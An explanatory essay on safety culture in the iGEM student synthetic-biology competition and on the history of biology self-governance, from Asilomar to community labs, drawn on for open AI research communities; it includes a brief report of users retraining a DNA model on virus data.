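# Building safety culture in open, student-driven research communities that use frontier AI tools

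## What iGEM is and what safety culture means

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) is a yearly contest in which teams of high school and university students design and build living things with new functions. It began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became a competition a year later. A non-profit foundation now runs it. More than 430 teams came to its latest final, in Paris from 13 to 16 November 2026 (Imtiaz, 2026, *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*).

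iGEM's organisers cannot supervise the work in 430 laboratories in person. Most of the students are beginners, and most leave after one season. The organisers have therefore had to find ways to keep the work safe without watching it, and they have been doing this for longer than any other student competition in the field. People who do AI research in the open face a similar problem, and some of iGEM's methods may work for them.

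Synthetic biology applies engineering principles to living systems. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries an instruction for the cell, usually for making a protein. Synthetic biologists treat these stretches as parts they can combine. One part switches a gene on, another makes the cell glow, and a cell with both may glow only when a certain chemical is present. *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners* (Salisbury) gives the example of glowing bacteria like these, which can serve as pollution sensors.

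In 2024, for example, a student team from Stockholm wanted bacteria to make the guanine crystals that give some cosmetics their shimmer. Cosmetics makers otherwise get these crystals from fish scales, or use mined mica instead. *Meeting report* (Daumiller, de Ancos Jimeno and colleagues, 2025) describes how the students gave the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* two genes for producing guanine, and designed a second piece of DNA to make the gene that breaks down guanine less active. They showed that the bacteria were using the two added genes, but had not yet shown that any crystals formed.

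### From a project idea to the final in Paris

Teams start to form a few months before the season opens in early spring. At Wageningen University in the Netherlands, a first meeting draws 20 to 40 students, who then meet weekly to debate ideas while the less committed gradually drop out. Garcia Morales, Savelkoul and colleagues (2022), in *Ten simple rules for building an enthusiastic iGEM team*, aim for a final group of 10 to 12. If more than one good idea is left, all students and supervisors vote. Some teams are larger. The one that Universität Heidelberg (2026) sent to Paris had 20 students.

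Supervisors lead the early meetings and then step back to act as coaches. Garcia Morales and colleagues do not think the topic has to match the supervisors' expertise, since students should pick what interests them and supervisors can learn too. This is probably good teaching, but it weakens safety because there may be nobody close to the project who knows the hazards of its organism or method well. Experience does not build up within the team either, since each year's team is new.

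Teams design their projects in spring and work in the laboratory in summer. Aarhus University, for example, has set aside June to August for its 2027 team. The students use a kit of standard DNA parts, called BioBricks, and parts of their own design, which they can order from commercial DNA suppliers that partner with iGEM. Some also use AI. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium that wanted to use bacteria to remove heavy metals from wastewater used AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, to work out the structure of its metal-binding proteins.

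In autumn the teams write everything up on a public website and prepare a presentation. iGEM (2021) set a firm deadline of 1 October that year for the final safety form and froze the teams' websites, DNA parts and computer code on 21 October. The competition is open by design because later teams are supposed to build on earlier teams' work.

At the final, judges award a bronze, silver or gold medal to every team that meets the criteria for it, so teams don't compete with each other for medals. Separate prizes go to the best projects. The medal criteria include good documentation and Human Practices, which is work on how the project affects the world outside the laboratory. In *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, Bao, who coordinated iGEM's Human Practices committee, calls this governing through the structure of the competition. iGEM has no legal power over anyone, so much of its influence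 over teams comes from the medals.

Five teams competed in iGEM in 2004. By 2019 there were 353, from more than 40 countries according to *Principles of synthetic biology*. The number fell to 249 in the pandemic year of 2020, then recovered to 343 in 2021 and 397 in 2023. Head counts are harder to compare. Bao gives more than 8,000 participants for 2023, while Salisbury gives 5,000 students for 2026, even though the number of teams grew in between. The larger figure may include supervisors, or people who never travelled to the final. The share of high school teams has also risen.

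### Accidents, misuse and dual-use research

iGEM's *Working Safely*, a page of guidance for teams, distinguishes the risk of accidents from the risk of deliberate misuse. The two call for different precautions.

Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of biological material and accidental exposure to it. It includes gloves, careful waste disposal, safe storage and the choice of organism. The Stockholm students knew of wild bacteria that make guanine crystals. They chose to rebuild that ability in a low-risk laboratory strain of *E. coli*, partly because that would be safer if anyone later produced the crystals on a large scale.

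Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological material, tools or knowledge. One simple measure is to keep an up-to-date list of the people who may open a laboratory's freezer. The word causes confusion because its usage differs between fields and even within them, so Olsen and Lee (2025), in *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, advise teachers to settle on a definition before a discussion starts.

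Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm. In one of the invented cases that Olsen and Lee offer for classroom use, a researcher trains a computer model on influenza data to forecast which strains vaccine makers should prepare for. The model forecasts well, but she and her supervisor hesitate to publish it because someone with bad intentions might also learn from it. Nobody has spilled anything or broken a rule, and gloves or a locked freezer would not help, because her worry is about sharing the result itself.

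### Safety culture

Rules can only cover hazards that somebody has foreseen. In 2016 a University of Minnesota team set out to build a gene drive, a genetic element that can spread itself through a wild population. iGEM had no policy on gene drives at the time. The students did not get it to work, and iGEM regards the episode as a near miss, according to *iGEM and Gene Drives*. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but showed that a safeguard had failed. When no rule covers a hazard, safety depends heavily on whether the people involved notice the problem and speak up.

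Safety culture is the name for what makes them do so: the shared habits, beliefs, leadership and systems that lead people to look for risks and act on them without being watched. The most detailed attempt to pin it down for biology is a self-assessment framework, *Culture of Biosafety, Biosecurity, and Responsible Conduct in the Life Sciences* (2020), from an international working group that adapted it from work on nuclear plants. Government agencies and large institutions make up most of the group, but the iGEM Foundation and two community laboratories, Genspace and Baltimore Underground Science Space, belong to it as well. The group divides safety culture into four elements:

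- Management systems are the policies, procedures and training an organisation has in place, such as a procedure for what to do in an incident.
- The behaviour of leaders and staff covers what people actually do: whether a supervisor sets a good example, for instance, or whether staff feel able to report their own illness without fear for their jobs.
- Guiding principles shape decisions that no procedure settles. One of them is that after a mishap people ask what went wrong and not who was at fault.
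- Beliefs and attitudes are what individuals hold to be true and important, for example that a near miss is worth reporting at all.

Staff rate twenty statements on each element from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers of "not applicable" and "I don't know" score 0. The total out of 100 puts the element in a red, yellow or green band.

The working group illustrates the scoring with an invented respondent whose answers describe an organisation that has safety rules without a safety culture. The respondent gives full marks to the statements that the organisation holds regular emergency drills and explains its safety rules to new employees, but 1 point to the statement that it has an established way of telling staff about incidents and near misses. Asked whether safety information is readily available, the respondent ticks the box for "not applicable" or "I don't know". An inspector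 with a checklist would find the drills and the orientation sessions and might well be satisfied. But people in such a laboratory do not hear about each other's mistakes, so they cannot learn from them and may repeat them.

The overall score is 57 out of 100, in the yellow band. The exact number is only a rough guide, because the questionnaire repeats some statements in slightly different words and people may score the two versions differently. The invented respondent gives 4 points to one version of a statement about access lists and 2 to the other, and real respondents may be no more consistent. The working group advises organisations to check the survey against records, interviews and observation of what people do.

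Something similar seems to happen in real laboratories. Olsen and Lee write that everyone working in an American research laboratory must take biosafety training, and that some trainees do only what compliance requires. They give no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. Bao argues that dual-use questions in particular demand more than passive compliance. The influenza case illustrates this, because the researcher had permission for her work and only her own doubts made her stop before publishing.

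### Three safeguards and how to judge them

Communities like iGEM rely mainly on three safeguards. One is project review, in which someone outside the team examines its plans or results and can ask for changes or stop the work. iGEM gives this task to a Safety and Security Committee of outside experts. The Public Health Agency of Canada's Centre for Biosecurity has long had a member on the committee. The agency's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) describes a year of committee work spent writing guidance and reading the teams' safety forms. At the final, the committee takes up problems that judges have flagged and decides on any disciplinary action.

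Training in responsible conduct teaches people to recognise risks and think about the consequences of their work, and can include rewards for those who do this well. Much of this training is optional. Olsen and Lee knew of no required biosecurity class for general life science students in 2025, and they describe participation in the biosecurity programmes of iGEM and similar communities as mainly voluntary.

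Screening means checking what people ask for, and who they are, before they get it. In synthetic biology, the main form is order screening, in which DNA suppliers check the sequence and the customer. An AI company does something comparable when it checks who is using a model and for what.

A safeguard has stuck only if people still use it years later, it changes what they do, and it catches real problems. A form can survive for a decade just because nobody gets round to abolishing it, and an excellent workshop can disappear when the one organiser who cared about it leaves.

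| Safeguard | It has stuck if | It has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Project review | Reviewers still read the projects years later, teams change their plans in response, and reviewers find hazards that the teams had missed | Teams file their forms and carry on as before, or risky work first comes to light at the final |
| Training in responsible conduct | Every new intake still gets it, students alter projects because of it, and they raise concerns that no rule obliged them to raise | Students do the minimum for a certificate or a medal, or the training ends when its founder leaves |
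| Screening | Suppliers keep it up even when it costs them time and money, customers have to explain worrying orders, and the checks stop orders that should not go through | Suppliers drop it, customers simply go to one that does not check, or dangerous orders get through |

Whether a safeguard catches real problems is the hardest of these to establish. If a committee finds nothing wrong for five years, the projects may have been harmless, the committee may have scared off the risky ones, or it may have overlooked them, and the record looks the same in each case. To tell these apart, somebody has to test the safeguard, for example by sending a supplier a suspicious test order or by giving the same projects to a second set of reviewers. Near misses are also informative, though the same incident can reflect both well and badly on a community. The gene drive project got past iGEM's rules, which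 is a failure of the rules, but the organisers' response is evidence about the culture.

### Three settings in AI research

Developers of open-weight AI models publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Hackathon organisers bring people together for a day or a weekend to build something, often with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Academic AI laboratories without institutional review do research that doesn't need approval from a biosafety committee or ethics board, usually because it doesn't involve hazardous organisms or human subjects.

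Like iGEM, these settings have many young members, fast turnover, public results and little formal oversight. But the resemblance is uneven. Some open-weight models come from big companies with professional staff. Many iGEM teams work at universities with their own biosafety committees, so iGEM rarely has to be the only safeguard.

Another difference is time, and hackathons have the least. *The 2026 iGEM Startups BioHackathon* (Skenderovic, 2026) describes how 330 participants in 30 teams went from first ideas to final pitches at iGEM's own biology start-up hackathon between 27 and 29 March 2026. A reviewer who needs a week to answer a question can still help a team that has all summer, but the answer would come too late for a hackathon team.

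## Who sets the rules: Asilomar, early synthetic biology and community laboratories

An open research community that wants safety rules first has to settle who may write them and why members would follow them. Biologists have tried at least four answers since 1975. One explanation of the results, which fits most but not all of the cases, is that rules last when their author controls something members need, such as money, laboratory space or entry to a competition.

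### Asilomar and the power of the funder

The oldest case began in the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. No rule required her to tell anyone, but she mentioned the plan in a class discussion about safety. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz had not seriously considered this risk before, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), and she gave up the project.

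Within three years other researchers had made the technique work. Known as recombinant DNA, it involves joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside a host cell. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance and experiments with genes from animal viruses. They also called for a meeting, and in February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists or physicians, came to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reprints the recollections of one of the few who were neither, whose job was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

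The participants at Asilomar agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment. The lowest prohibited eating and smoking in the laboratory, and the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Since nobody knew the real risks, they called their risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down.

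All of this was advice until July 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of biomedical research, published similar guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. An institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded work, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains. It must also have a biosafety committee. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the minimum as five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

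Critics saw gaps in the rules at the time. The Asilomar organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but left him out. In the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion. At an NIH hearing in 1976, some speakers asked for more public representation, and others worried that private research would not have to follow the rules. NIH went ahead largely as its scientific experts had recommended.

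Not everyone covered by the guidelines followed them. Yi describes a breach in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers were racing to copy the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a young scientist there, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria) that he thought was allowed. NIH had approved it but had not yet certified it. His laboratory noticed the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria, and eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in the biochemist Herbert Boyer's laboratory, also at the university, wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

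Boyer had meanwhile founded a company, Genentech, which found a legal way round the guidelines. NIH was strict about human and animal genes mainly because unknown stretches of DNA might come along with them. Genentech hired chemists to build the insulin gene artificially instead of copying natural DNA. An artificial gene of known sequence also avoids much of the hazard the rules addressed, so although Yi treats this as a way of bypassing them, the guidelines arguably served their purpose, in a way nobody had planned.

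Ten years after Asilomar, the guidelines were still in force but much looser. NIH began relaxing them in late 1978. Over the following years it passed more decisions to the institutions and exempted some types of experiment, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. NIH's advisory committee had less and less of its original work to do, and it soon turned to experiments that transfer genes into people, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

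The guidelines have lasted half a century, but in August NIH proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) keeps compliance as a condition of grants. It would also require institutions to post their incident reports on a public website, even for minor accidents that they need not report to NIH. A single committee member could approve certain kinds of low-risk research on the whole committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid.

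### The anniversary meeting in 2025

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. They reached no common conclusion about self-governance, but over the next three months small groups of them wrote 27 "entreaties", or requests for others to engage with a problem. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that an entreaty needed endorsement from 10 per cent of attendees to be published, so publication did not require majority support.

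Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the 2025 entreaties had less force than the 1975 statement. On this account, the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into binding rules, while those who signed an entreaty in 2025 only asked other people to act, which left regulators with nothing to ratify. This is partly right, but it makes the 1975 statement sound firmer than it was. In that statement, the scientists "urged" individual researchers to use it as a guide until national codes existed. A funder could also turn a good entreaty into a grant condition, but no agency was waiting to do so in 2025.

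One example discussed at the meeting showed why goodwill might not be enough. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, had left the sequences of known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had trained the model on such data and posted the altered version online. The entreaty on AI proposed access levels for AI models, inspired by the biosafety levels for laboratories, but did not treat them as sufficient alone.

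Outsiders objected to the meeting itself. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that questioned the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, also published a participant's critical account. The participant met scientists who did not want to be governed at all, and thought the meeting had wasted a chance to strengthen self-regulation when the US government was unlikely to step in. The account draws on one person's conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the other 300 participants thought.

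Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in its particular rules. People who invoke that model tend to forget NIH's part in it. In April 2026, experts on AI and on nuclear and biological weapons met at the same venue. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting principles, which the conference secretariat itself adopted after discussions among more than 100 experts.

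### A vote that never took place

Synthetic biologists tried to hold their own Asilomar in May 2006, when their second international conference, SB2.0, met at the University of California, Berkeley. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at Berkeley's school of public policy, and two colleagues had written *From Understanding to Action*, a paper setting out security measures that the participants could adopt by vote. Researchers would insist that every company selling synthetic DNA check its orders for dangerous sequences, and might boycott companies that refused. They would also set up a confidential hotline for safety concerns and accept a duty to report dangerous behaviour.

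More than thirty civil society groups, including the technology watchdog ETC Group, published an open letter against the plan. They argued that researchers should not write the rules for a field in which they had careers and money at stake. They also thought the agenda was too narrow because it dealt with bioterrorism and neglected the environment, ownership and people's livelihoods. The groups wanted a wide public debate and government regulation.

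The vote did not take place. Instead, the organisers posted a draft declaration for public comment, which supported better screening software and further discussion but was not binding. A vote would probably not have bound anyone either, because synthetic biology had no membership list and people who had paid to attend a conference had no obvious right to decide for researchers who had not. The boycott was the only proposal with some means of enforcement, since researchers were the DNA companies' customers.

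The critics' concern about conflicts of interest was valid, but blocking the resolutions did not bring the regulation they wanted. The US government's screening guidance, issued some years later, was voluntary. Ten years after the conference, the resolutions were forgotten, but screening continued because the large DNA suppliers had agreed among themselves to do it. Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, traces that agreement to a newspaper story. In June 2006, weeks after SB2.0, the *Guardian* revealed that its reporters had bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. Oye says the companies acted because the story embarrassed them, and he gives the conference no role in their decision.

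### Social scientists inside the laboratory

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), took a different approach in the same year. It linked laboratories at Berkeley, MIT and other universities under the biochemical engineer Jay Keasling. Alongside its biological programmes, it ran one called Human Practices, led by the Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow and the MIT political scientist Kenneth Oye, whose account of the screening agreement appears above. Rabinow wanted social scientists to work with the biologists from the start and influence what they chose to build, rather than write a code or deal with the consequences after the design was finished.

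The collaboration went badly, and in 2010 Rabinow lost leadership of the programme. He and his colleague Gaymon Bennett gave their side in *Designing Human Practices* (2012). In their view, most of the biologists were indifferent, expected the social scientists to reassure the public and handle security questions for them, and had no intention of changing their own work. Rabinow also complained that the centre's leaders would not take responsibility for security.

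The centre's managers and NSF's reviewers thought the programme produced little that working biologists could use. They had asked for practical results, such as plans for dealing with security risks, but received anthropological theory. Drew Endy, a bioengineer who had helped to create iGEM, took over.

Each side has an interest in its own version, but both could be true. Biologists with experiments to finish may well ignore an anthropologist whose advice is hard to apply, and being ignored makes it harder for him to give advice they can use. Rabinow also had no bargaining power, because he could not hold up an experiment or a budget, while Keasling and NSF could decide whether his programme continued. NSF's funding kept a place for social questions in the centre but gave whoever held that place no authority over the biologists.

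Those left out were mostly people outside the universities, who had no more say in SynBERC than at Asilomar. The centre's NSF funding ended in 2016, and its successor, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, continued some of its security work. But SynBERC's more durable legacy is probably in iGEM, which adopted the name Human Practices and tied medals to it. iGEM's safety checks on student projects are also linked to SynBERC. A few days before the 2010 final, Endy and iGEM's president, Randy Rettberg, asked Oye to organise a quick safety review, and the committee he formed for it became permanent.

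### Codes and keys in amateur biology

Research funders can't impose rules on amateur biologists, since most of them pay for their own work. DIYbio, a network for people doing biology outside universities and companies, started in the Boston area in 2008. In 2011, delegates from local groups met in London and San Francisco and drafted two codes of ethics. Both included safe practices, openness, education and peaceful purposes. The European code also included modesty and accountability. Neither specified consequences for breaking it, and DIYbio could have done little to enforce them, because anyone could call themselves a DIY biologist.

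People already active in organised groups wrote the codes, but the most likely source of trouble was somebody working alone who had never heard of the meetings. There seem to have been few such people. When Grushkin, Kuiken and Millett surveyed 359 DIY biologists for *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (2013), only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home. The true share could be higher, because people who keep to themselves are less likely to answer a survey.

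Most amateurs used shared spaces, so the people who ran those spaces could enforce rules in a way that the codes could not. Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010, required its members to take safety training, restricted them to low-risk organisms and asked what they planned to do. Members who ignored these rules could lose access to benches and freezers that are expensive to replace at home. Like NIH, a community laboratory attaches conditions to something people want, but its conditions apply only on its own premises.

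From 2013, amateurs could also put questions to professional biosafety officers through DIYbio's website, free of charge. This must have helped careful people who had no university safety office to call, but not those who did not realise they had a question. Genspace, Baltimore Underground Science Space and others later collected their experience in a biosafety handbook for community laboratories, so that new ones would not have to write their rules from scratch.

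A few people ignored the codes in public stunts. At a San Francisco conference in October 2017, Josiah Zayner, whose company sold gene-editing kits to amateurs, injected his arm with DNA meant to alter a muscle gene. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of a small biotechnology company, injected himself on stage in Texas with an untested herpes treatment. There is no good evidence that either injection worked. Other DIY biologists criticised such displays but had no way to stop them.

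Zayner may not even have broken the codes, which did not cover experiments on oneself. He was open about what he was doing, and openness was one of their principles. Governments had more power to act because they could regulate sales. In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapy products for people to use on themselves was illegal, and in 2019 California passed a law requiring a warning on gene-editing kits. Codes are useful because well-meaning people can learn from them what their peers expect, but they cannot restrain someone who welcomes their peers' disapproval as good publicity.

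*Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020) still listed the codes among the community's biosecurity precautions a decade later, next to a statement of shared purpose from a meeting of community biologists at MIT. This shows that people still knew of the codes, but it is not evidence that the codes changed how anyone did an experiment.

### The FBI as a friendly contact

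Amateurs had reason to be nervous about the police. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, for possible bioterrorism. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. By then the FBI had become friendlier towards biologists. It sponsored iGEM, and in 2012 it invited amateurs to a conference in California.

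The FBI wanted people to call before something went wrong. *Undergraduate Synthetic-Biology Contest Mixes Fun With Serious Warnings* (Basken, 2012) describes a talk to the student teams by Edward You, an agent from the FBI's bioterrorism programme. He described an Australian project that had set out to make mice sterile with a modified virus and had made the virus lethal instead, and he stressed that the researchers had meant well. The FBI had agents in all 56 of its field offices looking for such contacts, willing to "have a cup of coffee" with anyone worried about their own research or someone else's.

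The best evidence that the FBI's outreach changed anyone's mind comes from iGEM's president, Rettberg. The *Guardian* reporters who bought the smallpox fragment had also tried to get smallpox parts from him. iGEM had none, and he found the request suspicious but did not report it. He told Oye that after the outreach he would have known to call the FBI. Oye thinks the world would have been less safe if Rettberg had called, because the newspaper might have had no scandal to print and the DNA companies no reason to start screening together. This is speculation, but it is a good reason not to assume that every early report improves safety.

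Outreach of this sort sets no rules and has no power over people who decline to meet. It also depends on a few personal relationships. Edward You told Basken that the approach might work only while the field had 10 or 20 major players. People, particularly foreign students, may be reluctant to admit an honest mistake to an agency that can prosecute them, so the agency can hardly replace an adviser within the community.

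### Where control is not enough

Much of the difference in whether these rules lasted comes from whether the rule-makers controlled something people needed. NIH could withhold grants, and its guidelines are still in force. The resolutions from SB2.0, which had no such leverage, came to nothing. Amateur biologists were often subject to both kinds of rule. Their community laboratories could enforce house rules, but the people who drafted the codes could not enforce them. iGEM can disqualify a team, which puts it closer to NIH than to DIYbio.

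But control does not guarantee obedience. The insulin researchers in San Francisco depended on an institution bound by the guidelines, but carried on after discovering the breach. They were in a race, and nobody from outside was checking. An organiser who can withhold a prize also has to find out what the teams are doing.

However, laboratories that took no government money also began to use the NIH guidelines, according to *Pathogen Security*, even though NIH had no power over them. They may have found it easier to adopt a respectable set of rules than to write one. Fear probably also played a part. When Oye asked managers of DNA companies why they followed voluntary screening guidance, they mentioned lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of stricter regulation, and said that the checks had so far lost them few customers. On this view, people follow a rule when doing so does them little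 harm and the alternative looks worse, whether or not the rule's author has power over them. The bills in Congress in the 1970s may have helped the NIH guidelines in the same way.

NIH kept changing its rules, which may also have mattered. If NIH had still required the 1976 precautions in 1985 for work that everyone by then knew to be harmless, more researchers would probably have found ways round them. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since Asilomar had nearly everything in its favour, including a funder, a threat of legislation and the most respected scientists in the field.

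Control can also weaken over time. Trump and colleagues point out that much synthetic biology now happens without NIH's money or even its knowledge, and NIH does not oversee research in other countries. Harsh control may speed this up. Oye found in 2012 that the DNA companies tended to turn away DIY biologists altogether, and he expected some of these biologists to buy cheap machines and make their own DNA once they could. Suppliers would then no longer see their orders.

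## How iGEM reviews student projects

iGEM's organisers can exclude a team, but they rarely see the inside of its laboratory, so they depend on what the students tell them. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) includes a blunt reminder of this: "If you don't tell us, we don't know." The organisers have built their review around a few forms in which teams describe their plans before the laboratory work starts and their results once it ends.

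### How the system grew

The committee Oye set up for the 2010 final had few rules to apply. David Gillum, a biosafety specialist who later joined it, points out that there are no international rules for synthetic biology, so iGEM has to write its own and keep them fair to teams from different countries. iGEM also faces some questions before any government has dealt with them, according to *Biology Without Borders*.

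In the early years the organisers seem mostly to have asked teams to report on safety. *Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology in the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM)* (Guan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) found that more teams were doing so and that their assessments were improving, though gaps remained. iGEM then developed a stricter screening programme with a group at MIT and used it in the 2013 season. *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* (McNamara, Oye and colleagues, 2014) argues that stronger safety policies let iGEM accept more kinds of project. Organisers who can assess a risky project can allow it on conditions, rather than having to reject it or accept it without knowing the risks.

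By 2014 iGEM had a White List of things that teams could use without asking, and a short request form called a check-in for everything else. The timetable in iGEM's *Safety/Learn More* (2015) is much like later ones. Teams described their laboratory and project by 26 June, sent check-ins throughout the summer and filed a final form by 28 August. iGEM later merged the June and August paperwork into one form that teams file twice. It also wrote a policy on gene drives after the Minnesota project.

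iGEM reviews its forms, White List, rules and policies before every season. Anyone who copies the system should copy this habit too, because a list of safe materials goes out of date as students find new things to do with them.

### Bans, exceptions and conditions

iGEM's rules come in three kinds, which differ mainly in what a team has to prove.

iGEM bans some activities outright. Teams may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory or test their products on people, including themselves. They also may not use the most dangerous microorganisms. Biologists sort microorganisms into four risk groups, from group 1, which is unlikely to make a healthy adult ill, to group 4, which causes severe disease that doctors often cannot treat. iGEM bans whole organisms from groups 3 and 4, and even single genetic parts from group 4.

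The ban on release in iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2021) also covers organisms that scientists have altered only by deleting DNA. Some governments do not count these organisms as genetically modified, but iGEM does, so a team cannot use national law to justify releasing one.

"No, but" rules, such as the one on gene drives, forbid something unless the committee makes an exception. A team that wants to build a gene drive must accept a set of safeguards, and the team and its supervisor must join a conference call with outside experts. Similar rules cover experiments on vertebrates and some other animals, such as octopuses and bees. The students must show that no alternative would work, that they will use as few animals as possible and that they will keep suffering to a minimum. To close loopholes, iGEM also requires permission when a team pays another laboratory to do the experiment or uses tissue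 from animals that other researchers killed for their own work, though not when it uses meat from a butcher.

"Yes, but" rules allow an activity under certain conditions. Teams may survey or interview people if they follow the law and their institution's ethics rules. They may work with human samples such as blood if the committee agrees in advance and they can show evidence of the relevant institutional or national review.

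The last two kinds are hard to tell apart, since both usually end with a reviewer reading a form. But students who want to use mice have to show that the experiment is necessary, while students who want to use blood samples mainly have to show that they will do the experiment properly.

Bans take reviewers almost no time to apply, and enthusiastic students cannot talk reviewers out of them. They also stop some harmless work. Exceptions and conditions avoid this, but only if someone competent is available to judge each case. An organiser with few experts will probably need more bans.

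iGEM has moved activities from one kind of rule to another. In 2021 it told teams not to release the products of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. In iGEM's *Safety Form*, which a team from Zhejiang University in China copied into an online questionnaire for its 2026 members, taking such a product outside is something a team can ask permission for. High school teams have seen the opposite change. According to iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025), they must now stay within the White List and can no longer request exceptions. This rules out animals, human samples and any organism that needs more than the most basic kind of laboratory. It makes the rules simpler for teenagers and saves reviewers' time, at the price of some projects that a careful teacher could have supervised.

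### One project from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to help aquarium owners detect high levels of nitrate, which builds up from fish waste and harms fish when there is too much of it. The students plan to make a laboratory strain of *E. coli* turn blue when the nitrate level is high. This project is about as harmless as synthetic biology gets, but it goes through the same review steps as any other.

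In spring the students compare their plan with the White List. iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2017) allows microorganisms from risk group 1 and gives their *E. coli* strain as an example. Testing the bacteria in a friend's aquarium would break the ban on release. A laboratory tank would avoid this, but the students would need permission to use fish, because fish are vertebrates. They decide instead to test the bacteria in water mixed with known amounts of nitrate, which is also a better experiment. They also want to survey aquarium owners, so they ask their university's ethics board straight away whether they need its approval, which can take months.

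The White List specifies what is allowed and leaves everything else to a reviewer. Under iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2014), anything not explicitly on the list needed a check-in, even if it did not appear among the examples of risky material. A list of forbidden items would let through any hazard that nobody had thought to include. Because a safe organism can still be part of a risky experiment, iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2019) also covers activities, such as experiments likely to help a pathogen escape common diagnostic tests.

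The list affects our students when a former team member offers them a tube of DNA from his freezer, which he says contains an improved nitrate sensor. Teams need permission for parts that do not come from a trusted commercial or institutional supplier, so the students send a check-in before they accept the tube. They explain what they want to use, what could go wrong and how they would deal with it. iGEM's safety staff answer first, according to iGEM's *Safety and Security Roles* (2021), and the Safety and Security Committee gives approval. In iGEM's *Safety/Check In* (2019), the staff expected to answer most requests within a few days and asked teams to write again if they heard nothing after a week.

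A reviewer would probably tell the aquarium team to order the sensor from a DNA company instead of using the tube, because nobody can be sure what is in it. The students would lose a few days but keep their project. If they had waited to ask until they had worked with the tube for months, they would have lost their results if the reviewer refused, which would have given them a good reason not to ask.

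Some check-ins take far more work. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* (2021) describes a request from a European team in 2018. The students wanted to use a group of genes that *Salmonella* bacteria need for infection, but only to help harmless *E. coli* release useful proteins. Their first message said the genes came from the type of *Salmonella* that causes typhoid, but their check-in form named a different type. When reviewers asked about this, the students found that the form was right.

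The correction mattered because the typhoid bacterium was on an international list of organisms that need an export licence, and the students planned to buy from a Canadian supplier. Committee members searched the literature and found that the genes did the same job in the typhoid bacterium and the unlisted type. They could not tell whether the export rules covered near-identical genes from the unlisted type. The committee's Canadian member asked Canada's export officials, but nobody could promise an answer before the season ended. The team bought the material inside the European Union instead. Both iGEM and the university's biosafety committee approved the laboratory work.

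This single request took a microbiologist's knowledge, a government contact and a lot of patience. It went well partly because the students had been open about what they wanted. If they had named only the unlisted type from the start, reviewers would have had no contradiction to notice.

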